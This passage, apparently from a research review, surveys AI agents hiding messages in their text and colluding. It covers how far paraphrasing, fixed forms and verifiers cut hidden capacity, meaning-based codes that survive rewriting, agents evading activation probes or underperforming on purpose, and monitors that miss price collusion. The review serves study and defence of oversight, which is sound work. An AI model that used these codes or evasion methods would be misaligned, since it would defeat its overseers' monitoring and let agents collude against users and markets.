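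Paraphrasing nearly always reduced the total hidden information to below two bits per answer, or about three bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that most reduced the quality of the answers got more than one bit through.

A kilobyte holds about 150 to 200 words of English. At three bits per kilobyte, leaking the 16,000-bit customer file from the earlier example would take more than five megabytes of text, and sending a long chain of hidden reasoning would be impractical. But a thousand-word message could still carry about 18 bits, and the diagnosis needs only one. A channel can also leak unevenly around its average rate. In the example of the 30-bit string, one answer in 12 would reveal the whole string and the other 11 would reveal nothing.

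Some messages, such as those hidden in invented acronyms, are hard to remove. An invented acronym gets through if the receiver recognises it as a message but the paraphraser takes it for a real acronym. If the receiver and paraphraser each spot the message independently with probability *q*, about *nq*(1 − *q*) bits of an *n*-bit message survive. For a 30-bit message, that is 7.5 bits at *q* = 0.5 and 2.7 bits at *q* = 0.9. Penalising suspicious-looking answers ruled out the most blatant cases, but a more cautious version of the scheme still got about two bits through without looking suspicious.

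Roger and Greenblatt also describe choices that a weak paraphraser can't safely redo. It may flag a large prime number in cryptographic code as possibly hiding something, yet be unable to produce another one. It may also be unable to determine whether two steps in a program can be swapped without breaking it. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices where a standard one exists, such as a prime number from a common library.

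### What has changed since 2023

Roger and Greenblatt assumed that the defender can adjust the paraphraser after the senders have adapted. They left out senders that exploit the weaknesses of one particular paraphraser, because a defender could retrain it to fix those weaknesses. In a running system, the agents can keep adapting too. Mathew and colleagues found that training can produce codes that survive paraphrasing, and the pairs studied by Dineen and colleagues partly rebuilt their communication when a paraphraser rewrote every message from the start.

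Even a code that hasn't adapted to rewriting may partly survive it. Dineen and colleagues found 28 rewrites of established messages where both versions kept to the facts. The receiver had read all 28 originals correctly, and it read 12 of the rewrites correctly, compared with about seven expected from guessing.

A suitable paraphraser is also harder to find now. It has to be too weak to take part in the scheme but good enough to rewrite the sender's work. GPT-3.5 met both conditions in 2023, at least for maths. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 can follow a rule for hiding messages without a scratchpad, so a cautious operator might have to choose a paraphraser well below the sender's level. Roger and Greenblatt warned that rewriting by a much weaker model could reduce quality too much.

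Operators may also want to save effort by rewriting only messages that look suspicious. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, measured how this affects the defence. They hid messages in answers by two small open models, using two codes. One code swapped synonyms to carry one to four bits per answer. The other used the next hidden bit to choose each token from the model's eight most likely candidates. A small Google model then rewrote either every answer or only those that a detector had flagged. They counted a message as stopped if the receiver couldn't recover all of it.

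| Out of 104 in each row | Rewrite everything | Looser detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Clean answers rewritten | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The strict detector aimed to flag no more than 1% of clean answers. It flagged one clean answer and one synonym message, so against the synonym code it was no better than flagging texts at random. A few synonym swaps hardly change a text's statistics, whereas the token-choice code was much easier to detect because it made the model choose unlikely words throughout the answer. A system that rewrites only flagged texts is therefore less likely to rewrite a message the better it is hidden.

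A sender can take advantage of this difference. In Dimgba and Williams's tests with the looser detector, six of 48 senders got their message through, rising to 12 when senders could switch to the other code after a failure. Every success used synonyms. With so few cases, the increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Making the paraphraser's wording less predictable didn't help. Ten of 312 randomised rewrites (3%) left a synonym message intact, compared with one of 104 predictable rewrites (1%).

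In these tests, a message also counted as stopped if any of its bits was wrong. If one bit of a four-bit message is wrong, the other three might still be enough to do harm.

### What no paraphraser can remove

Motwani and colleagues prove a limit on how much hidden information can survive an ideal paraphraser. In their account, a model given task *x* first picks a meaning, with probabilities *h*(*x*), and then picks words to express it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and chooses the words again, so the hidden channel can carry at most *H*(*h*(*x*)) bits, the entropy of the choice of meaning.

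Suppose the logistics agent can truthfully mention any one of four things, each equally often, and also has ten free choices between synonyms. It could hide up to 12 bits in the original message. After ideal paraphrasing, it could hide at most two bits, through its choice of what to mention. If the task also left it only one thing to say, it could hide nothing.

The theorem limits how much hidden information can get through but doesn't prove that any does, although a signal such as the mention of a wet road would. Motwani and colleagues don't expect senders to reach this limit in practice, partly because words are ambiguous. "She has wings" could describe a bird or be a metaphor, and a receiver can't always tell which the sender meant.

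To go below the ceiling, the paraphraser would have to change what the message says. Suppose an agent lists five independent checks in the order it did them. There are 120 possible orders, enough to encode about 6.9 bits. The paraphraser could shuffle the list, but the agent may have done one check early because of an urgent request the paraphraser never saw. The paraphraser can't tell an order chosen for the work from one chosen as a signal, and shuffling could leave the two agents with conflicting records of what happened.

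### Six codes and two paraphrasers

Anwar and colleagues tested the distinction between wording and meaning on summaries of loan applications. In their invented data, the bank approves every English applicant and rejects every Welsh one. An applicant's finances predict the decision only about 70% of the time, so a reader who does better must have learned the nationality. The researchers trained an open Qwen model to hide the nationality in its summaries and, as a separate task, to read a summary and predict the decision. They used six codes, two each based on formatting, wording and meaning. Before any rewriting, the model reading the summaries predicted the decision correctly 100% of the time with all six.

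They then had the original Qwen model paraphrase 1,000 summaries per code under two sets of instructions. The mild instructions, adapted from Anthropic's check for encoded reasoning, were to keep every detail. The aggressive ones were to preserve the meaning but disrupt anything that might carry a signal, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure. A model compared 100 original summaries per code with their aggressive rewrites, and the last column shows how often it found that the rewrite had damaged the content.

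| Code | Type | Receiver's accuracy after mild rewriting | After aggressive rewriting | Content damaged by aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | Formatting | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | Formatting | 96% | 74% | 12% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Wording | 84% | 38% | 24% |
| Active or passive sentences | Wording | 50% | 52% | 16% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | Meaning | 100% | 95% | 19% |
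| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | Meaning | 100% | 100% | 14% |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only the code based on the choice between active and passive sentences. It left the capital letters in the headings, which a one-line program could have removed. The aggressive paraphraser disrupted all four codes based on formatting and wording, but left the two based on meaning almost untouched.

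If the two nationalities were about equally common, the receiver's 38% accuracy for "employment" and "job" was worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The most likely reason is that the paraphraser often replaced one word with the other. A receiver that noticed this could reverse the code and be right 62% of the time. Assuming symmetrical errors, mild rewriting reduced the information per summary from one bit to about 0.37, and aggressive rewriting reduced it to about 0.04. Even 0.04 bits per summary would add up over many summaries about the same fact.

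The aggressive paraphraser made mistakes that matter to a bank. It turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones and 12 years into "a decade and a half". Other figures became vague or disappeared. To see whether this affected decisions, the researchers had a separately trained model judge 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal. Aggressive rewriting lowered the model's overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but made it more likely to approve applicants. Its accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applicants who should have been approved and fell from 67% to 59% on those who should have been rejected. The rewriting often removed details that would have counted against an applicant, such as high expenses and negative cash flow.

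One of the two codes based on meaning uses invented risk categories. These don't appear in the loan application, so a monitor could catch them by checking against it. The other code is harder to catch because it relies on judgement. One summary presents a degree as a sign of earning potential and another presents the same degree as overqualification, and neither gets a fact wrong.

The researchers planted all six codes, so the results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail against codes that models develop in training. Those codes might be less sharply defined and easier to disrupt. But the test also gave the paraphraser an advantage, because the receiver had learned each code from original summaries and had no chance to adapt to rewritten ones.

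### Telling the paraphraser what to look for

A paraphraser is better at removing hidden signals if it is told what might carry them. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals can be hidden in patterns of reasoning, which an ordinary paraphraser keeps as part of the content. They then described the relevant pattern to the paraphraser and told it to smooth that pattern out while keeping the rest of the meaning.

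They tried this on hard science questions with three open models and one pattern. After ordinary paraphrasing, the receiver recovered 89% to 99% of the hidden messages in full. After targeted paraphrasing, it recovered 41% with one model and about 20% with the other two. The messages were only four or five bits long, so guessing would have got about one in 20 right. Assuming all the messages were of average length, Roger and Greenblatt's formula gives roughly 0.2 to 0.9 bits of remaining information per message.

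The targeted paraphraser had an accurate description of the pattern, which a monitor would normally have to guess. A monitor could try to remove every pattern it could think of, but some, such as checking an intermediate result, are also part of good reasoning. The choice of paraphraser also made a large difference. When Zhou and May used a different model for the ordinary rewriting of maths answers, recovery fell by 38 points for one sender and rose by 29 for another. A test with one paraphraser is therefore weak evidence of how well another would work.

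Anwar and colleagues tried making the hidden content readable instead of erasing it. They trained a small paraphraser to rewrite the reasoning of a model that had learned to reason about coin flips in code words. The paraphraser was rewarded when a model that didn't know the code words could use the text as well as the one that did, and penalised if the rewrite changed the original model's answer. It learned to make the reasoning understandable to both models, with little loss to the original. However, the code had only four words, and the training required a copy of the model that knew them, a comparable model that didn't, and a task with known answers. A monitor facing an unfamiliar code might have none of these.

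### Forms, fixed fields and budgets

A paraphraser has more to remove when the message format allows more freedom, so a stricter defence restricts the format beforehand. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which an agent must declare in advance what kinds of action its task requires. A gateway carries out only those actions, so the agent can't send arbitrary data to the outside world. For highly sensitive work, the agent's messages must follow a template or consist of fields with a fixed list of permitted values. The gateway also pads messages to a standard size, releases them at set times and limits how many an agent can send.

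Suppose the logistics agents replace their sentences with a form that has two fields, one for the delivery day, with five options, and one for the status of the crates, which can be ready, nearly ready or delayed. There are 15 ways to fill it in, so a form can carry at most 3.9 bits, and most of that capacity goes to the real delivery information. A hidden message can use only the choices that the facts leave open. If an agent is free to deliver on Monday or Tuesday, it can hide one bit in that choice, so a limit of ten such forms a day keeps the leak to at most ten bits a day.

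The size and timing rules block signals that the form alone would allow. Even a form whose content never varies can carry one bit, depending on whether it is sent. An agent that can choose the hour at which it sends its daily report can hide log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits in that choice. A gateway can block this signal by releasing all reports at midnight.

Zhao and colleagues expect some channels to remain, and list timing, length, the decision to act or not, and the choice among legitimate contents. They aim to make these channels carry too little information for practical use. Their paper presents a design without measurements, so it doesn't show how much information would still get through. By Schroeder de Witt's argument, even a channel that carries very little can be enough to convey the one fact that matters.

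*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) describes a stricter defence, in which a small program called the verifier accepts a message only if it is in the one permitted form. Two messages that differ only in the order of their fields become identical, and the verifier rejects unapproved alternative names for the same tool. This prevents the sender from hiding information in wording or formatting, but if a task allows *M* acceptable plans and the sender can choose among them, the sender can still hide log₂ *M* bits in that choice.

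Tailor removes that choice too. When several plans are acceptable, a public random number decides between them, and the sender must attach a proof that it followed the rule. This resembles Lampson's masking of the bill. In the strictest tests, programs trained to extract the hidden information from the messages did no better than guessing. Leaks were more of a problem in broader tests, especially in planning and tool use, where many plans are acceptable. The rule also works only if someone can list the acceptable plans in advance, which is feasible for delivery slots but probably not for a summary of a medical history.

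### What the defences cost

Mild rewriting is cheap but adds delay. Roger and Greenblatt calculated that, at October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's output would add about 5% to the cost. It would add about 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast and couldn't start until GPT-4 had finished. Two agents that exchange many short messages would incur this delay at every step.

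How much rewriting affects quality depends on the task. On the maths questions, GPT-3.5's rewrites kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage and did better than fresh solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. On the general requests, rewriting reduced the score by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt expect larger losses where the exact words matter, as in poetry or in editing someone's prose for clarity. Rewriting would do little harm to a summary of crate deliveries, but it might damage a carefully hedged medical opinion.

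Fixed forms can't carry information they have no field for. An agent that notices something odd about a shipment can't report it if the form allows only "ready", "nearly ready" and "delayed", and adding a comments box would again let agents hide signals in their wording. Strict verification is also slow. In Tailor's tests, a turn with a full proof took a median of 27.5 seconds, so a 60-message exchange would take almost half an hour. Checking proofs for only a sample of turns cut the delay on the remaining turns to less than a thousandth of a second, but most messages then go through without a proof.

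The simplest way to restrict a model's written reasoning is to forbid it entirely. Zhou and May found that this lowered accuracy by 20 to 33 percentage points on the science questions and by 28 to 43 points on maths. It would also remove the chain of thought, which is often the monitor's best evidence of what the model is trying to do.

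## Detecting a code from behaviour and internal activations

A monitor can also leave messages as they are and study how they affect the receiver's behaviour. No statistical test can find a perfectly hidden message in the text itself, but the message helps the sender only if it eventually changes what the receiver does. In the earlier example, the debt collector demands early repayment from exactly the customers who are about to default. Anyone who compared the demands with the later defaults would see that the collector had information it should not have had.

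Dineen and colleagues relied on this when they swapped one message for another and watched the receiver's choice change. They already knew which facts the sender was supposed to hide. A monitor that doesn't know whether a code exists needs some way to tell how the receiver would have behaved without one.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues get this comparison from a second reader, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both readers do the same task, first without the suspicious text and then with it. Let *I*_rec be the improvement in the receiver's best achievable score when it gets the text, and *I*_sen the improvement in the comparison reader's. The steganographic gap is the difference between them:

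Δ = *I*_rec − *I*_sen

Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap:

Δ̃ = 1 − *I*_sen / *I*_rec

Suppose half of all patients have a certain diagnosis, and an agent writes summaries that shouldn't reveal it. Without a summary, the receiver and the comparison reader each guess correctly 50% of the time. With one, the receiver's accuracy rises by 40 percentage points to 90%, and the comparison reader's rises by 10 points to 60%. The gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means that three quarters of the summary's useful information about the diagnosis is available only to the receiver.

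The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is. One bit that reveals a coming default can produce a large gap, while a thousand hidden bits irrelevant to the task produce none. Statistical tests on text find long payloads more easily than short ones, so the gap is better suited to detecting the small, well-chosen leaks that worry Schroeder de Witt.

### Coin flips in code words

To check that the measure works as expected, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a model to track a coin through a series of flips. The first reasoned in plain words. The second learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third learned the same code but could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each version then tried to name the coin's final state from its own reasoning or another version's.

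| Version that wrote the reasoning | Comparison reader | Writer's improvement | Comparison reader's improvement | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four code words | Plain words | 52 points | about 4 points | 0.92 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Two code words | Plain words | 50 points | about 15 points | 0.70 |

When the same version played both roles, the gap was close to zero, as it should be.

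The gap was 0.29 in one case and 0.70 in another, even though the comparison reader lacked two code words in both. A reader that has half of a code can probably infer much of the rest from context, so counting the words it lacks is a poor substitute for measuring its performance.

The readers in the table had to answer immediately. In another test, the researchers made the comparison reader think for longer about reasoning that used "Sun" and "Moon" by adding the word "Wait" to keep it going. The longer it thought, the smaller the gap became and the more often it worked out explicitly that "Sun" meant heads. This happened with both a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a much smaller one. A large gap may therefore mean only that the reader needs time to work out the code. Extra time might help less if the code has more than two words or the task has a less obvious structure than coin flips.

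### The choice of reader and task

The result also depends on which model serves as the comparison reader. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it planted a hidden flaw in a program, then asked several models to recover the secret input that would trigger the flaw. The gap was smaller when the comparison reader was GPT-4.1 than when it was a GPT-5 model, although GPT-5 is more capable. Related models may share enough habits to read part of each other's cipher, or GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have limited its performance. If shared habits are the reason, a monitor that uses a comparison reader from the sender's model family will underestimate how much is hidden from other readers.

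A comparison reader that is too weak can cause a false alarm, because it may miss information that nobody hid. The researchers suggest repeating the test with several readers of different ability. If the gap persists even with very capable readers, a hidden code is a more likely explanation than a difference in skill.

The choice of task matters just as much. In one test, the researchers scrambled the letters in a model's reasoning but left the numbers intact. The gap was near zero on maths questions, because the numbers were enough to find the answer, but it was large when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated. A monitor that uses the wrong task will find nothing, so Anwar and colleagues propose a set of tasks, each matched to a known threat.

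A text can also leak information without producing a gap. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a warm or cold tone that depended on the applicant's nationality. The model predicted the biased loan decisions from the summaries with 88% accuracy, and so did the original model, which lacked this training. Any capable reader could infer the decisions from the tone, so nothing was hidden by this definition. A bank would still want to know about the bias, but would need a different test to find it.

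The method works under three conditions:

- The monitor can intercept the text and show it to both readers.
- It can observe their responses in a controlled setting, where a harmful action does no damage.
- The hidden message affects those responses before the test ends.

A chain of thought usually meets all three conditions, but messages between agents often fail the last one. For example, a cloud agent that learned a diagnosis and only stored it for its owner would do the delegated job exactly as before.

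A receiver that knows about the test could also do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues reply that the receiver would have to match the comparison reader's score, which is difficult if it doesn't know which model is used for comparison.

### Rewording a message and replaying it

Denamganaï observes the receiver in its ordinary work, so there is no need to choose a task. If a message's wording carries a code, the intended receiver should react to the exact words, while an outsider in the same position should not.

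The test uses the exact prompt the partner received, taken from the logs. A paraphraser rewords the sender's last message without changing its meaning. The monitor then runs the partner's model several times with the original message and several times with the reworded one, and measures how much its actions change. It does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that has the same role and public history but none of the partner's private instructions, memory or notes. The score is the change in the partner's actions minus the change in the outsider's.

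The test measures the change by adding up the differences in how often each action occurs and dividing by two. Suppose the partner lowers its price in all five replies to the original message, but after the rewording lowers it once and raises it four times. The change is (0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.8. Models also vary when the prompt stays the same, so the test subtracts the change between two sets of replies to the original message. If that change is 0.2, the partner's corrected change is 0.6. If the outsider's actions vary no more than usual, the score is also 0.6.

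Denamganaï tried this in the simulated market mentioned earlier, where a DeepSeek model ran all three sellers and all three buyers. They traded for ten hours, and each seller could send the others one short remark an hour. In the markets with a code, a script wrote one seller's remarks, and the first letter of each remark signalled whether to hold or lower the price.

Each of the five conditions had ten markets. The last condition takes up two rows because the seller's openly stated plan sometimes agreed with the code and sometimes contradicted it. The final column shows how many markets a monitor flagged for collusion after reading every seller's messages.

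| Condition | Score | 95% interval | Markets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, neutral remarks | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, openly stated plan | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated plan that agree | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated plan that conflict | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | the same markets |

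The scores separate the markets with a code from those without one. Where the seller stated its plan openly, the outsider reacted slightly to its messages, so the low score there can't be explained by the outsider ignoring them.

The monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, could not distinguish the conditions. When it read only the coding seller's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets. It could not have recognised the code, because the script generated the same kind of remarks with and without one. It also did not flag the openly stated plans, presumably because one seller announcing a price doesn't look like coordination.

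When the detector read everyone's messages, it flagged more markets without collusion than markets with the code alone, and it never identified the colluding pair. The nine false alarms are debatable because those sellers openly discussed price floors, even though nobody had told them to collude, and a competition regulator would probably want to know about that.

Each score in the table pools 40 replayed hours from up to ten markets. The results therefore show that the conditions differ on average, but not how often the test would wrongly flag a pair in a single market, which matters most to someone running a market. The test also takes a lot of computation, using 46 model replies, including its checks, for each message it examined.

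The test can't find a signal carried by a message's meaning, because a faithful rewording preserves the signal and the partner acts as before. It also can't find collusion that needs no messages, as in the markets with a joint bonus and neutral remarks. Colluders that expect the test could authenticate their messages, so that the partner ignores a reworded copy. A code spread over several messages might also go undetected, since the test changes only the last one.

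A code that comes from the model's training is another problem, because an outsider built on the same model would know it too. For example, two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol expected the same weather code without any practice, and a third copy used as the outsider would probably react to it as the partner did. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider model from another company but hasn't tried it.

### Blackjack with a hidden card count

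A model's internal activations may reveal collusion that doesn't show in its words. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to look for it. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The training data came from committees of four agents choosing between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. Two of the agents had secret instructions to push for the worse option.

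The researchers used these discussions to find the direction in which the colluders' activations differed most reliably from those of honest agents. An agent's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. They then tried five ways of turning four agents' activations into one verdict on the group. One takes the highest score, and another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. A third measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the scores.

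The researchers next applied these methods to blackjack without further training. One player counted cards and hid hints about the count in ordinary table talk, and its partner bet more when the remaining cards favoured the players. Each pair invented a new code before its game and played alongside two honest players. The test included 20 games with collusion and 20 without.

The researchers report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen game with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best method reached 0.99 or 1.00 on each of four open models: Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 70B, a DeepSeek-R1 model and gpt-oss-20B. Reading the transcripts worked much less well. Even after seeing examples from the committees, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 games with collusion.

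The best method varied by model, but a monitor would have to pick one in advance. On gpt-oss-20B, comparing the agents' activations with one another gave 0.99, taking the highest score gave 0.74, and comparing the top two scores with the bottom two gave 0.40. On the DeepSeek model, comparing activations was the weakest of the five methods, at 0.76.

Twenty honest games are also too few to measure a low false-alarm rate, because a single false alarm makes the rate 5%. On six other kinds of collusion, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, the best method on Llama detected only 38% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

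Rose and colleagues suggest combining weak evidence over many interactions. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each interaction, it multiplies the total by a number above 1 if the activations look collusive and below 1 if they look honest. An alarm goes off if the total reaches 100. If honest behaviour multiplies the total by no more than 1 on average, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however many interactions are monitored. Colluders that raise the total by half each time would set off the alarm after 12 interactions. The researchers have not yet tested this method.

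The researchers tested whether the probes could detect collusion that nobody had ordered. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check properly, and they often approved it anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Two of the five methods did better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.64, and the other three scored about 0.5. It isn't clear that the agents were colluding, since they may have just judged the work badly.

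### Colluding or only told to collude

In the committee data, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well by detecting only the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction along with a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe trained the same way as the original could not separate the colluders from the refusers (AUROC 0.46).

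Timing had also inflated the results. The original test scored each committee after the vote, when a rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option reached 0.99 without using activations. When Mohsin and Rahman scored the discussions before the vote, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the original type of probe caught only 6% of attempts.

They then trained a better probe that included refusers among its honest examples, and it caught 86%. But it still relied mostly on the prompt. When they reran the model on the same public messages without the instruction or the private messages, the AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

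To separate the decision to collude from the instruction to do so, researchers gave agents identical prompts and let each one choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices still reached an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations contain some trace of the decision. However, the probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and training it on more examples didn't help.

These experiments used committees and code reviews, so they don't show what the probes detected in the blackjack games. But the card counters had also been told to collude, so the same explanation could account for the near-perfect scores.

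A probe that recognises secret instructions would still be useful where the operator can't see them. If an attacker planted one in a document that the health-records assistant read, the operator would want to know even if the assistant had refused to follow it. But detecting the instruction wouldn't prove that the assistant had obeyed it.

An attacker might instead train the goal into the model. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned agents on the replies of colluders, with the instruction removed, and the better probe distinguished them from honest agents almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. However, at the alarm threshold set on the earlier data, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups. An operator would have to use traffic known to be honest to reset the threshold for each new system. The probe may also have detected some other trace of the colluders' replies rather than the goal.

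Agents can partly evade the probe when asked to. In another test, the researchers told the colluders that a monitor was reading their activations and asked them to try to get past it. The probe then caught 55% of attempts, down from 87%, though lowering the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss. The researchers had not trained the agents to evade the probe, and such training could make them better at it.

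### Agents from different organisations

When the agents belong to different companies, a monitor is unlikely to have access to all their activations or private prompts. In August 2026, Ghanem proposed a detector for this situation that uses only messages, tool calls and their timing.

In one of the paper's examples, suppliers' agents bid for contracts on a platform. A few of the agents secretly take turns winning, and signal whose turn it is through the phrasing or timing of their bids. Each bid looks reasonable, so the detector compares the agents' behaviour with the results over many rounds.

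Suppose that over 20 rounds one supplier's agent opens ten bids in one way and ten in another, and two other suppliers win ten rounds each. In 18 of the rounds, the opening matches the winner. A monitor can test whether this could be chance by shuffling the winners many times and counting how often the match is at least as close. It should also count shuffles with two matches or fewer, since it doesn't know which opening stands for which supplier. A pattern this strong would turn up about once in 900 shuffles. But a monitor that checked 900 unrelated features of the bids would expect to find about one such pattern by chance.

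The proposed detector combines several tests of this kind, including tests of word frequencies, timing and the order of tool calls, into one score. It sets the alarm level so that only 1% or 0.1% of runs without collusion exceed it. Ghanem plans to test it in groups of 4 to 16 agents, against colluders that try variations of their code after each round and keep the ones that lower the detector's score while still carrying enough information.

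The paper's performance figures are placeholders for future experiments, so nobody knows yet how well the detector works. Ghanem expects it to struggle with payloads spread over many sessions if it restarts in each one. Linking an agent's records across sessions would let the monitor pool the evidence, provided the agent keeps a stable identity.

### What each method needs and whom it implicates

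| Method | Access needed | False alarms | Evidence about who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steganographic gap | The text, the receiver's model and a comparable one, and a task with known answers | Likely if the comparison reader is too weak | The receiver can use hidden information |
| Partner-outsider test | Logged prompts and a way to rerun the partner's model | Average score near zero without a code, but no rate for single markets | The partner acts on the sender's exact wording |
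| Rose and colleagues' probes | Activations of every agent | 38% of cases caught at a 1% rate on varied tasks | Mostly which agents received a secret instruction |
| Ghanem's detector | Messages, tool calls and timing | Target of 1% or 0.1%, not yet measured | Which agents' behaviour tracks the results |

Denamganaï argues that the partner-outsider test implicates both sides, since one sends the code and the other acts on it. The test provides stronger evidence against the partner. Suppose a logistics agent has learned that one supplier writes "almost ready" when a shipment is running late and "nearly ready" when it is on time. If the agent plans around this habit, it will react to the exact wording, and an outsider without its memory will not. The supplier may be revealing the delays unintentionally. Two honest agents that had developed a convenient shorthand would also produce this result.

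The probes have a similar problem. One of Mohsin and Rahman's methods identified the colluding group exactly, without being given its size. But in those tests the colluders were also the agents with the secret instruction, so the method may only have detected which agents had received it. In a bidding market, two agents can also act alike without colluding, because they run on the same model and react to the same news.

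The methods a monitor can use may depend on what it has access to. The user in the opening example controls the assistant with the health records but not the cloud agent that receives its messages. The partner-outsider test would need the cloud agent's private prompt, and a company collecting diagnoses would have strong reason to withhold it. If the assistant runs on an open model, the user could probe its activations, but that would cover only the sender.

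## What has been observed in real systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments designed to produce or detect hidden signals. Outside such experiments, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of AI systems passing hidden messages in ordinary wording. Anthropic has checked some of its models' reasoning for hidden content, and people took a few events in 2025 and 2026 for hidden signalling.

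### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Anthropic's check comes from Fabien Roger, who had earlier tested paraphrasing as a defence with Greenblatt. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, asked whether an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet owed any of its skill at maths to encoded reasoning. The check has four steps:

1. The reasoning model solves problems, and the researchers save its chains of thought.
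2. Another model paraphrases them.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the base model, which has had no training in reasoning, on the original chains of thought and a second copy on the paraphrases.
4. Each copy solves problems from beginning to end, writing its own reasoning, and the researchers compare the scores.

If the exact wording carried hidden steps, the first copy could learn to write and use them. The second copy should score lower, because the paraphraser would have destroyed those steps.

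The second copy scored only about 1.4 percentage points lower. When Roger repeated the check with weaker base models, scores were much lower, but models trained on paraphrases still did about as well as those trained on originals. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning did not contribute significantly to this version's maths performance.

A reader asked how Roger could know that the model had no code, rather than that the paraphraser had failed to break one. Roger agreed that this was a concern and offered a rough upper limit on how much a code could be helping the model. The paraphrases looked different enough from the originals that they had probably broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and hidden meaning. If breaking a fifth of a code lowers performance by 1.4 points, the whole code adds at most about 7. Writing out its reasoning improved the model's performance by more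 than 50 points. By the same arithmetic, a 5-point difference in a future model could mean a code that adds as much as 25 points, and Roger said a 5-point difference would be very concerning.

The limit holds only if the score falls in proportion to the damage. A code that repeated every step in several places might lose a fifth of its marks and still work perfectly. A code carried by the meaning of the text could survive intact. In the loan summaries, mild rewriting with instructions adapted from this check fully removed only one of the six codes.

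Anwar and colleagues also point out that the base model might fail to learn any code in the original reasoning from a limited number of examples, and then both copies would do equally well without it. This seems quite possible, since some of Schulz and colleagues' models still couldn't disguise their reasoning after 10,000 training steps on perfect examples.

A large difference would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have dropped a legitimate step from the argument or produced text that is harder to learn from for reasons unrelated to any hidden code. The check is therefore most useful for flagging cases that need a closer look.

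In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have publicly reported tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning. They cited Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026), a document on the model's abilities and safety tests.

The same model was one of three affected by a training error, along with Claude Mythos and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the function that calculates rewards. A reward that depends on the reasoning can teach a model to change how it writes, as happened with the penalised words in the experiment by Skaf and colleagues. Redwood Research says the error significantly lowers its confidence that the reasoning would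 reveal an intention to misbehave. The error doesn't show that any of the three models learned to hide something, but it makes a reliable check more important.

### The odd vocabulary of o3

Schoen and colleagues published a passage in 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 reasons in very unusual words. Anwar and colleagues reproduce the passage without deciding what it is. Such words are common in o3's reasoning. For example, o3 uses "overshadow" far more than a human writer would.

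The words may have a meaning that outside readers can't see, or they may be a harmless side effect of training. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing keeps the reasoning in good English, and a model could get into the habit of using a word that happened to appear in many successful attempts, even if the word didn't contribute to the answer.

If o3 used odd words such as "overshadow" as often in simple arithmetic as in tests of whether a model deceives people, they would look more like filler. The examples people have discussed can't show whether the words are filler, because someone selected them and they come mainly from deception tests. A better test would be to swap the odd words for other odd words and see whether o3's answers change, much as Schulz and colleagues altered their models' hidden notes.

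Even if the words do carry content, anyone who reads the passage notices that something is strange, so this would at most be visibly coded reasoning.

### A message board in plain text

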